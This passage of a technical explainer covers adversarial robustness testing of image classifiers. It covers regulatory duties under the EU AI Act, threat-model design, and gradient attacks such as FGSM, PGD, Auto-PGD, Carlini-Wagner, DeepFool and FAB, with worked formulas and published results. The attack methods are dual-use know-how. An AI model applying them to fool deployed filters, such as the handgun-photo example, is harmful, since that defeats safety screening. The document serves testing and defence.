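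In tests based on loss of performance, a system passes if the loss is smaller than the threshold. This rule is too lenient for a model that was inaccurate to begin with. Rusak and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost only two percentage points under attack, so it would pass at almost any threshold, even though it mislabels about two in five clean images. Also requiring a minimum robust accuracy would catch this problem.

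For adversarial robustness, ISO proposes measuring the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum change to the input. The methods it names include PGD and the Fast Gradient Sign Method. The latter takes a single step along the gradient and can miss errors that a longer search would find, so a team could use a method named in the draft and still get a misleadingly good result.

### A working example: the JATIC tools

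The US Defense Department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) programme develops software for testing AI systems, with separate tools for dataset shift, natural perturbations and attacks.

The shift tool is part of a package called DataEval. According to OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools*, it identifies statistical differences between training data and the data a system receives in operation. These differences are a useful warning, but they do not show how much accuracy the model loses. To measure that loss, the tester still needs labelled examples from the new setting.

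The software company Kitware developed the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which generates realistic changes to images, such as those caused by sensors. Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* describes NRTK as a way to evaluate networks under previously unknown conditions. HEART provides the adversarial attacks. IBM Research built it using selected methods from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library. HEART classifies attacks by the type of change, whether someone could carry them out physically, and whether the attacker has full access to the model (white-box) or sees only its outputs (black-box).

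NRTK and HEART both work with MAITE, a standard interface for evaluating models. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* describes how to connect NRTK's image changes to MAITE. A team can then use the same model, images and scoring code for the noise test in NRTK and the attack in HEART, which makes the noise result a fair baseline for the attack result.

HEART's *DoD Tutorial* follows a fictional engineer testing an object detector for drones. Before any attack, she resizes the images to 800 by 800 pixels, specifies the pixel range and rescaling constants, and runs the detector on the images. She then computes its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the predicted boxes and labels match a reference. The detector scores 1 on five images, and she moves on to the attack.

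The order is right, but the perfect score doesn't show that the detector is accurate. The tutorial's code uses the detector's own most confident predictions as the reference boxes, so the check compares the model with itself, and a poor detector could also score 1. Such boxes can be used to measure how far an attack changes the model's output, but establishing clean accuracy requires boxes drawn or checked by people.

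The department's checklist for responsible AI, in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, also lists the tests without setting an order. Natural and adversarial perturbations share one line, followed by adversarial attack, drift and data poisoning, and human error. It also covers testing each component alone and then together with the others, which matters for a drone whose camera and software both affect what the detector receives.

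### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 15 and 55 of the EU's AI Act are directly relevant to adversarial testing. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as large language models. Both articles place the duty on the provider, which is the organisation that develops the system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

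High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. Annex III lists sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement.

Article 15(4) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Article 15(5) requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their vulnerabilities. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, the measures for this must address adversarial examples, poisoned training data and other attacks "where appropriate". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match paragraph 4 to machine-learning research on robustness to noise and distribution shift, and paragraph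 5 to research on adversarial robustness. Good results on noise and shift tests would therefore not show that a system meets paragraph 5.

Article 15 does not explicitly call for an adversarial test, and it sets no ε or pass mark, but it is hard to see how a provider could show that its measures against adversarial examples work without running one. The duty applies to the whole system. Nolte and colleagues read it as requiring providers to assess each component and then combine the results, so attacking the neural network alone would not be enough.

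These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the technical standards were late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The dates in force as of December 2026 are:

| Duty | Who must comply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | providers of high-risk systems under Annex III | from 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15 | providers of high-risk systems under Annex I | from 2 August 2028 |
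| Article 55 | providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | since 2 August 2025 |

High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The same regulation removed machinery from the products to which Article 15 applies directly, and the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules.

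Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, is more explicit about testing. It requires providers to evaluate their models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to things like public health or security. This testing is broader than a search for small changes to an image, and includes attempts to get around a language model's safety measures. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the European Commission is reviewing.

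The European Commission's text of *Recital 114* calls for the evaluations especially before a model is first placed on the market, with internal or independent external testers as appropriate. Recitals explain a law's purpose and are not strictly binding. The Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, according to its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can request access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover.

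Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent requirement for general-purpose models to withstand noise or distribution shift. So the Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable models but does not require a noise or shift test first.

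## Specifying the attacker before testing

A threat model is a written set of assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and resources. Without one, the claim that a classifier is robust is trivially false, because an attacker with no limits can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The limits also determine which attacks would refute a claim. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a defence that is claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5 but is broken by L-infinity changes below 0.1. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a change can have an L2 length of 5.5, so the break is worth knowing about but doesn't refute the original claim.

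### Goal: any error or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer. The untargeted test is harder for a model to pass, sometimes by a wide margin. For the panda photograph that Ford and colleagues examined, getting any wrong label took only about an eighth as much change to the image as getting the label "miniature poodle".

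The untargeted goal suits a system in which every mistake is serious, and it gives the more conservative estimate of robustness. But it also counts errors that no attacker would bother to cause. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and mistaking one kind of terrier for another counts the same as mistaking a terrier for a lorry.

When only one kind of error does harm, the attacker's goal is better defined as causing that error than as causing any error. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose owners may care only about malicious files that are classified as harmless. The test should then start only from malicious files.

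### Knowledge: from full access to the final answer only

Partial knowledge, often called gray-box access, falls between white-box and black-box access. For example, an attacker might know the network's design but not its weights. Black-box attackers may see the score for each label or only the predicted label.

The case for white-box testing rests on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and querying the system does not reveal it. Fresh random numbers at each prediction qualify, but a fixed list of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. White-box testing is also practical, because a tester who works for the developer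 already has access to the weights, and errors usually take longer to find without them.

One can argue for assuming a weaker attacker because few outsiders have the model's weights. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both submit inputs to their model and obtain the model itself. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model itself was not required. Another 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs but not see the outputs, so an attacker would have to prepare the attack on a different model and hope that it also worked on the target. The respondents came largely from social media, online communities and personal contacts, and the survey asked about the access that companies allow, so it does not cover stolen weights.

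I would treat white-box and black-box tests as complementary. A white-box test measures the model's weakness, and a black-box test estimates how much of that weakness an outsider could exploit.

The threat model should also state whether the attacker or the defender moves last. The test should normally let the attacker move last, because attackers can usually study a finished product. If they had to settle on a method before the defender trained the model, the defender could collect examples of it and train on them.

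### Permitted change: what the attacker may submit

The most detailed account of this choice comes from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They distinguish five sets of rules and looked for a realistic example of each:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can detect | They found no compelling one |
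| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that a person would take for a real one | An advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Any input that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | Something that unlocks a stolen phone by face recognition |

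Most image tests use a norm and a budget, ε, a limit closest to the first row. A computer can check this limit instantly, and a gradient attack can search within it. The wider rules are closer to what attackers do, but people may have to judge whether each altered input still qualifies, and any search covers only a small part of what the rules allow.

### What a budget of 8/255 means

The usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every value by up to eight levels.

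Across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the L2 length is greatest when every value moves by the full eight levels:

√(3,072 × (8/255)²) = (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74

Every image allows a change of this length, because any value between 0 and 255 has room to move eight levels in at least one direction.

| Common budget | Values per image | Levels, if all values change equally | Most levels one value can change | Largest L2 length |
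|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 3,072 | 8 | 8 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3,072 | 2.3 | 127 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 150,528 | 4 | 4 | 6.1 |
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 784 | 76 | 76 | 8.4 |

The two CIFAR-10 budgets overlap, but neither contains the other. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can change a single value by half the brightness range but can't move all the values by eight levels. The L-infinity budget allows the second change but not the first. A model can therefore do well under one budget and badly under the other.

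These budgets are conventions and do not mark the point at which people start to notice a change. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but produces a large change under any of these norms. Two pictures can also be at the same L2 distance from an original even though one looks almost identical to it and the other looks plainly damaged.

### Why the true label must survive

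The test scores an altered image against the original label. If the attacker turns a 3 into a convincing 8 and the model outputs "8", the test counts a correct answer as an error. A model could pass only by ignoring a real change in the digit. Norm budgets are meant to prevent this by keeping alterations so small that the original label still applies.

The distance between images with different true labels limits how large ε can usefully be. If two such images are less than 2ε apart, some third image lies within ε of both. Whatever label the model gives that image will be wrong for at least one of them, so no model can pass on both. Under L-infinity, with pixel values scaled to [0, 1], this is true of every pair at an ε of 0.5, because the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is 60% of that value.

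A tester can choose the budget ε by starting with any limit the real attacker faces, showing people images altered by the full amount, and lowering ε if they no longer agree on the label. Also testing at the conventional ε allows comparison with published models, and reporting several budgets makes the result less dependent on any one choice.

Outside image recognition, preserving the label may mean preserving what the input does. Altered malware must still run, and an altered phishing page must deceive its victim as well as the detector. Yuan's doctoral dissertation, which included a user study, examined whether altered pages still do both. Small numerical changes can also produce impossible inputs. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network-security classifiers in which attacks designed for images produced such inputs.

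### Resources: steps, queries and time

For a white-box attack, the main resource is the number of search steps. An attacker who has the weights can keep searching for weeks, so a low limit reflects the tester's computing budget more than the attacker's limits. A stricter test continues until extra effort finds almost nothing new. That point may come fairly early. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found diminishing returns when a gradient-guided attack examined more candidate changes at each step.

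Query limits are more realistic, because a company can count requests and block accounts. But the limits in research often differ from those in industry. Grosse and colleagues compared 11 black-box attack papers with their survey. The attacks in eight of the papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents reported as their limit. Another 36.5% allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% allowed unlimited queries. A tester who doesn't know the eventual limit would do better to test at 50 queries and at 100,000 than at 500.

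A strict limit on queries or time gives a fairer estimate of today's risk, but the result no longer applies if the company relaxes its controls.

### NIST's taxonomy

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides standard names for many parts of an attacker specification. It sorts attacks on predictive systems by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to make the system unavailable, to make it produce wrong outputs (an integrity violation) or to extract private information. The six capabilities are control of training data, control of the model, control of test inputs, control of source code, query access and "label limit", which covers restrictions on changing training labels.

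Most adversarial tests of a classifier fall under two integrity entries in NIST's taxonomy: evasion (NISTAML.022) and black-box evasion (NISTAML.025). Evasion requires the attacker to control test inputs, and black-box evasion also requires query access to the model. Attacks that use inputs chosen to slow the model down belong under availability. A tester can use the taxonomy to state which attacks a test covered, but still has to choose ε and the pass mark, because the taxonomy has no recommendation on how much risk to accept.

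NIST released a draft successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026. According to the announcement (NIST, 2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which take actions as well as give answers, and includes a new index for those attacks. The announcement mentions no change to the evasion entries, and Vassilev and colleagues still list "evasion" among the draft's keywords. The draft uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the 2025 edition has "AI". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* traces the new term to a September 2026 executive order. Comments are open until 18 December 2026, so a test plan written before the final version should cite the 2025 identifiers.

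### Do real attackers make small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly have no reason to limit themselves to small changes. Well over fifty papers on defences had assumed an attacker who receives a random image and can make only changes with a small norm. Many of them presented this as a security problem, often using the example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. But someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works every time. A car that copes safely with a missing sign is also better protected against an altered one.

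They add that an attacker who may choose the starting image can simply look for one the model already gets wrong. Adversarial training can make this easier, because it often lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees. In his view, the number of errors matters less to security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. He suggests weighting clean and attacked accuracy by how often attackers will be present. In Rusak and colleagues' figures for ResNet-50, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images by 14.7 points and raises it under attack by 40.4. It therefore raises the weighted average only if attacks make up more than 14.7/(14.7 + 40.4), or about 27%, of inputs, which is far more than most products face.

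The evidence about real attackers mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an American identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, in which people wore masks or presented deepfakes and pictures of others. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a case from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). Among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, and the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders lack the gradients and that the features of network traffic depend on one another too closely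 to be adjusted freely.

However, the phishing sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would exclude any attack good enough to make the detector confident. An attacker can also search without gradients. The 2025 malware study considers one who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best.

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a controlled measurement with exact rules, which lets different teams test the same claim. They also argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, who can do more.

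I find the first argument stronger than the second. Someone who uploads an image file can make any small change to it, but someone who sends network traffic often can't, so a failure under a norm may involve inputs that nobody could produce. A good score under a norm carries over to other attacks even less reliably. Gilmer and colleagues tested an MNIST network that had withstood every published attack within L-infinity 0.3. When they changed only the background of the images, its accuracy fell to zero. In another attack they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and half the time they found an error within six queries.

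### A sample threat model: a marketplace's handgun filter

Suppose an online marketplace bans handguns and uses an image classifier to block photographs of them. The plan below includes a security test, based on what sellers can do, and a controlled measurement for comparing versions of the classifier. Its numbers are illustrative.

| | Security test | Controlled measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A seller who wants to list a handgun | The same seller, with a copy of the model |
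| Goal | The filter allows a photograph of a handgun | The same |
| Knowledge | Final answer only: allowed or blocked | White-box, including any defence |
| Starting image | Any of 20 photographs of the same gun | One fixed photograph of each gun |
| Permitted change | Any edit after which two people who have not seen the original both recognise a handgun | L-infinity 8/255, applied after resizing and before rescaling |
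| Resources | 20 uploads per gun and one hour of editing | Search until doubling the steps lowers robust accuracy by less than half a point |
| Test cases | 500 handguns | The same 500 |
| Attacker succeeds if | At least one upload gets through | The search finds an allowed image |
| Pass mark | Success on at most 5% of guns | None; compare with the previous version |
| NIST entry | NISTAML.025 | NISTAML.022 |
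| Excluded | Tampering with training data, hacked staff accounts, listings without a photograph | The same |

The limit of 20 uploads assumes that the marketplace suspends a seller after 20 blocked photographs. The team should separately measure how often the filter blocks harmless photographs. These errors do not count as successes for the attacker, but without this measurement, a filter that blocked everything would pass both tests.

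If the seller can choose the photograph, the filter's accuracy on unaltered photographs matters a great deal. Suppose it misses 2% of unaltered handgun photographs and the misses are independent. A seller with 20 of them then has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, chance of getting at least one through without editing anything. Photographs of the same gun resemble one another, so the real chance would probably be lower. With independent misses, meeting the 5% pass mark would require a miss rate of no more than about 0.26% per unaltered photograph.

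## Attacks that follow the model's gradients

Gradient attacks fall into two groups. The fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and Auto-PGD limit the size of the perturbation to a fixed value, ε, and try to maximize the loss within that limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool and FAB search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label.

A fixed-budget attack looks for an error within a set distance ε of each image, so testing a second budget takes a second run. A minimum-distance attack returns the smallest distance at which it found an error for each image. The robust accuracy at any ε is then the share of images whose distance is greater than ε. Carlini and colleagues accept both the worst-case loss within a budget and the average smallest distance to an error as definitions of robustness.

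### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

Here ∇ₓ loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input values, and the sign function turns positive slopes into +1 and negative slopes into −1. Every value therefore moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. This suits the L-infinity norm, which limits the change to each value separately.

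Take a linear score with 3,072 weights, one for each value of a CIFAR-10 image, and let every weight be 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. At ε = 8/255, each value can shift the score by 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.0003. FGSM makes all the shifts point the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the directions were random, most of the shifts would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.017. If the label changes when the score falls by 0.5, FGSM would change it but the random shifts would not. Goodfellow and colleagues use this kind of calculation to argue that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to produce adversarial examples.

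For a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM finds the worst change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 its error rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network they trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Training the same kind of network on random changes of ±0.25 per pixel only reduced the error to 86.2%, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. They tested this last network with the same one-step attack it had trained on, so a longer search might well have found more errors.

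FGSM measures the slopes only at the original image, but they change as the image changes. A direction that raises the loss at first may therefore stop raising it long before the perturbation reaches the full ε. FGSM can also jump over a small region of errors.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and measures the slopes again after each one:

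xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget or the valid brightness range to the nearest permitted value. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget.

The table follows one pixel with an original brightness of 120 on the 0 to 255 scale. The budget is eight levels, so the pixel must stay between 112 and 128. Each step is two levels.

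| Step | Slope of the loss | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | | | 123 |
| 1 | positive | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | positive | 127 | 127 |
| 3 | positive | 129 | 128 |
| 4 | positive | 130 | 128 |
| 5 | negative | 126 | 126 |

Projection stops the pixel at 128 in steps 3 and 4. By step 5, changes elsewhere in the image have reversed the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel, so it moves back. If that gradient was positive at the original image, FGSM would have moved the pixel to 128 and left it there.

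Under L2, each step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the whole change whenever its length exceeds ε.

Following the gradient can end at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though the loss is higher elsewhere in the budget. Another random start may reach a higher loss, so testers often run PGD several times.

The number of steps multiplied by their size has to cover the full range. Ten steps of one level each can move a pixel by at most ten levels, but the range is 16 levels wide, so a run that starts near one edge can't reach the other.

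In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) describe PGD as the most popular white-box attack. They blame its failures mainly on the cross-entropy loss and the fixed step size.

### Why the choice of loss matters

Let zᵢ be the classifier's score for label i, and pᵢ the matching probability. For an image with true label y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

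−(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + the sum over the other labels of pᵢ ∇zᵢ

If the model is almost certain of the true label, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the terms are close to zero. PGD under L-infinity uses only the sign of the slope, so it can still work with a very small one. But a computer rounds extremely small slopes to zero, and PGD doesn't change a pixel whose slope is zero.

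Suppose the true label's score is 11 points above the next label's. The next label's probability is then about 0.00002, which is small but large enough for PGD to use. Multiplying every score by ten changes no predicted label, but it raises the lead to 110 points and lowers that probability to about 10⁻⁴⁸, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. This form of gradient masking leaves PGD with no gradient to follow, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

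It has produced some very misleading results. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, attacked a published CIFAR-10 network under L-infinity at 8/255, first as it was and then with its scores divided by a million:

| Attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, original scores | ε/10 or ε/2 | 90.2% |
| PGD, scores divided by a million | ε/10 | 12.9% |
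| PGD, scores divided by a million | ε/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB, original scores | none needed | 0.3% |

One remedy is to use the scores directly. The Carlini-Wagner loss is the highest wrong score minus the true score, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. It doesn't fade as the model becomes confident, although extreme rescaling could still cause numerical trouble. To remove the scale altogether, Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss in their 2020 paper ("logits" is another word for the scores):

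DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the true label scores 12 and the next two labels score 9 and 4, the DLR loss is −3/8, or −0.375. Multiplying all the scores by a million doesn't change the loss. If the attack lowers the true label's score to 9 and raises the second label's score to 9.5, the loss becomes 0.5/5.5, or about 0.09. A positive loss means the model now predicts the wrong label.

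DLR needs at least three labels, so for a filter that only allows or blocks a photograph, the tester can use the plain difference between the two scores instead.

### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

PGD can repeatedly overshoot the best point if its fixed step size is too large, and may never reach it if the step size is too small. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few steps at any fixed size except a very small one, and that very small steps gave no better results in the end. Their Auto-PGD starts with large steps and shortens them only when progress slows. The tester chooses only the total number of steps.

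1. The first step size is 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one edge of the budget to the other.
2. Each new point combines 75% of the current projected step with 25% of the previous movement. This momentum steadies the search while the steps are large.
3. At set checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves it if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step size didn't change at that checkpoint.
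4. After each halving, the search returns to the best point found so far.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come at about steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The run first searches widely within the budget, then refines the best candidate. A longer run spends more steps on the wide search, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run may look less successful than a complete 100-step run.

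Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models designed to resist L-infinity attacks. The table gives average robust accuracy, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. The PGD row shows the version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.8% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
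| Auto-PGD | 54.0% | 49.5% | 48.5% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by 4 to 5.5 points, while the automatic step size lowered it by 1 or 2. A tester with time for only one improvement to a standard PGD attack should probably change the loss. The Carlini-Wagner and DLR losses have similar averages, but on individual models Carlini-Wagner did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Cross-entropy still worked best against models that include randomness.

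### What the path of an attack reveals

PGD produces a series of altered images, and most tests keep only the result. A study from August 2026 examined the whole series. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small network three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. One version had ordinary training and the other two had adversarial training, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule measured robust accuracy using 20 steps of PGD and three random starts:

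| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule then recorded one path for each of 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The average loss rose almost identically in the two adversarially trained models, differing by only 0.05 at the last step. Their robust accuracy differed by 60 points, so Durgule concludes that loss curves are an unreliable guide to robustness.

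The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the published paths are for ε = 0.1, where the two models' robust accuracies are only 2.3 points apart, so similar loss curves are unsurprising. The 60-point gap appears at ε = 0.2. The curves do show that an attack at one ε can fail to reveal a collapse at a larger one.

The evidence about gradient direction is better. Durgule measured how closely the gradients at successive steps agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At the first step, agreement averaged 0.76 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the model trained at 0.2. The two models were about equally robust at the budget used, so gradient agreement is evidently not a reliable sign of how robust a model is.

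Durgule found that the step at which the model first misclassified each image was more informative. The ordinary model misclassified most images after one step, while the model trained at 0.2 classified many correctly through all 20. The share of images classified correctly at every step is the robust accuracy on those images under a single start, so this measure partly repeats the usual score. The experiment also covers only one small network and one dataset.

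The path is still useful for checking the attack. If the loss stays flat from the first step on nearly every image, the tester should suspect vanishing gradients or a programming error before concluding that the model is robust.

### The smallest change: the Carlini-Wagner attack

Szegedy and colleagues had searched for small adversarial changes by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the cross-entropy loss for a chosen wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the weighted sum but replaced the loss. For a target label t, their L2 attack solves

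minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · g(x′)

where g(x′) = max(highest score other than t − score of t, −κ)

The second term falls as the target label's score approaches the highest score among the other labels. With κ = 0, it stops falling once the two scores are equal, and the search can then focus on making the change smaller. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target leads by κ points, which gives a more confident error but requires a larger change. *Torchattacks* (2020) gives the untargeted form, in which g is the true label's score minus the highest score among the wrong labels, with the same floor of −κ.

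The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping pixels after each step can confuse optimisers that use momentum, so Carlini and Wagner express each pixel as

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and search over w. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so any value of w gives a valid pixel.

The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. If c is too low, the search doesn't change the label, and if it is too high, the search moves straight to the nearest error without keeping the change small. In tests on handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. They therefore used binary search to try 20 values of c for each image, and ran 10,000 steps at each value.

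They compared seven versions of g. With random target labels, the version based on score differences succeeded on every digit, with an average L2 change of 3.47. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time but needed an average change of 4.35. Three versions based on probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of the images. The slope of the cross-entropy loss was about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the misclassified one, so no single value of c can balance the loss against the size of the change at both places.

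Defensive distillation trains a second network to imitate the first network's softened probabilities. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on 100% of images.

Such a thorough search takes a lot of computation. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing c to save time, but a badly chosen c can make a fragile model look robust. Because the changes are so small, rounding pixels to whole brightness levels may also undo the misclassification. Carlini and Wagner rounded every image before counting a success and, where necessary, adjusted single pixels afterwards to restore the attack.

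### Heading for the boundary: DeepFool and FAB

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced a faster way to find a small adversarial change. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the L2 distance to the decision boundary. If the earlier linear score, with 3,072 weights of 0.01, is 0.5 above the threshold, the L2 distance is 0.5 divided by the weight vector's length of 0.554, or about 0.90. Under L-infinity, the distance is 0.5/30.72, or about four brightness levels. FGSM at eight levels would find the error but would not show that about four levels were enough.

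DeepFool treats a network as linear at the current image, moves to the estimated boundary, and repeats until the label changes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the step for several labels. For each wrong label ℓ, DeepFool estimates the distance to its boundary with the true label y as

|z_ℓ − z_y| / ‖∇z_ℓ − ∇z_y‖₂

and picks the label with the smallest estimate. Writing w for ∇z_ℓ − ∇z_y, it then moves the image by

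(|z_ℓ − z_y| / ‖w‖₂²) · w

DeepFool stops at the first misclassified image it finds, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that this need not be the one closest to the original. Each step starts from the latest image and does not account for that image's distance from the original.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), from Croce and Hein's 2019 paper, corrects for the drift:

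1. FAB estimates the nearest boundary as DeepFool does.
2. It finds the point on that boundary nearest to the current image and the point nearest to the original, keeping all pixels in the valid range.
3. It moves to a weighted average of the two points, plus a small overshoot to help it cross the true boundary. The original's point gets at most 10% of the weight in the CIFAR-10 settings.
4. If the label has changed, FAB records the image, moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues.
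5. At the end, it searches the line between the original and the best adversarial example for a closer one.

FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying the model's scores by a constant doesn't affect it. In the 2019 paper, Croce and Hein compared it with other attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets each. These are the average robust accuracies:

| Norm | DeepFool | PGD, 100 restarts | FAB, 100 restarts |
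|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 58.8% | 46.1% | 45.5% |
| L2 | 56.1% | 44.9% | 35.6% |
| L1 | not tested | 49.5% | 29.5% |

DeepFool's figures are far too high to use as a robustness estimate, though it can quickly find some error. FAB beat PGD by a large margin only under L2 and L1. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger under L-infinity and L2. PGD used cross-entropy in this comparison, so the results don't show how FAB would perform against PGD with a better loss.

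FAB can also fail completely. In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, it did not lower the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model that scored 79.3% on clean images. Auto-PGD lowered the same model's accuracy to 40.0% with cross-entropy and to 32.3% with a targeted version of DLR. FAB does not depend on the scale of the model's scores, which protects it from one kind of gradient masking but evidently not from all kinds.

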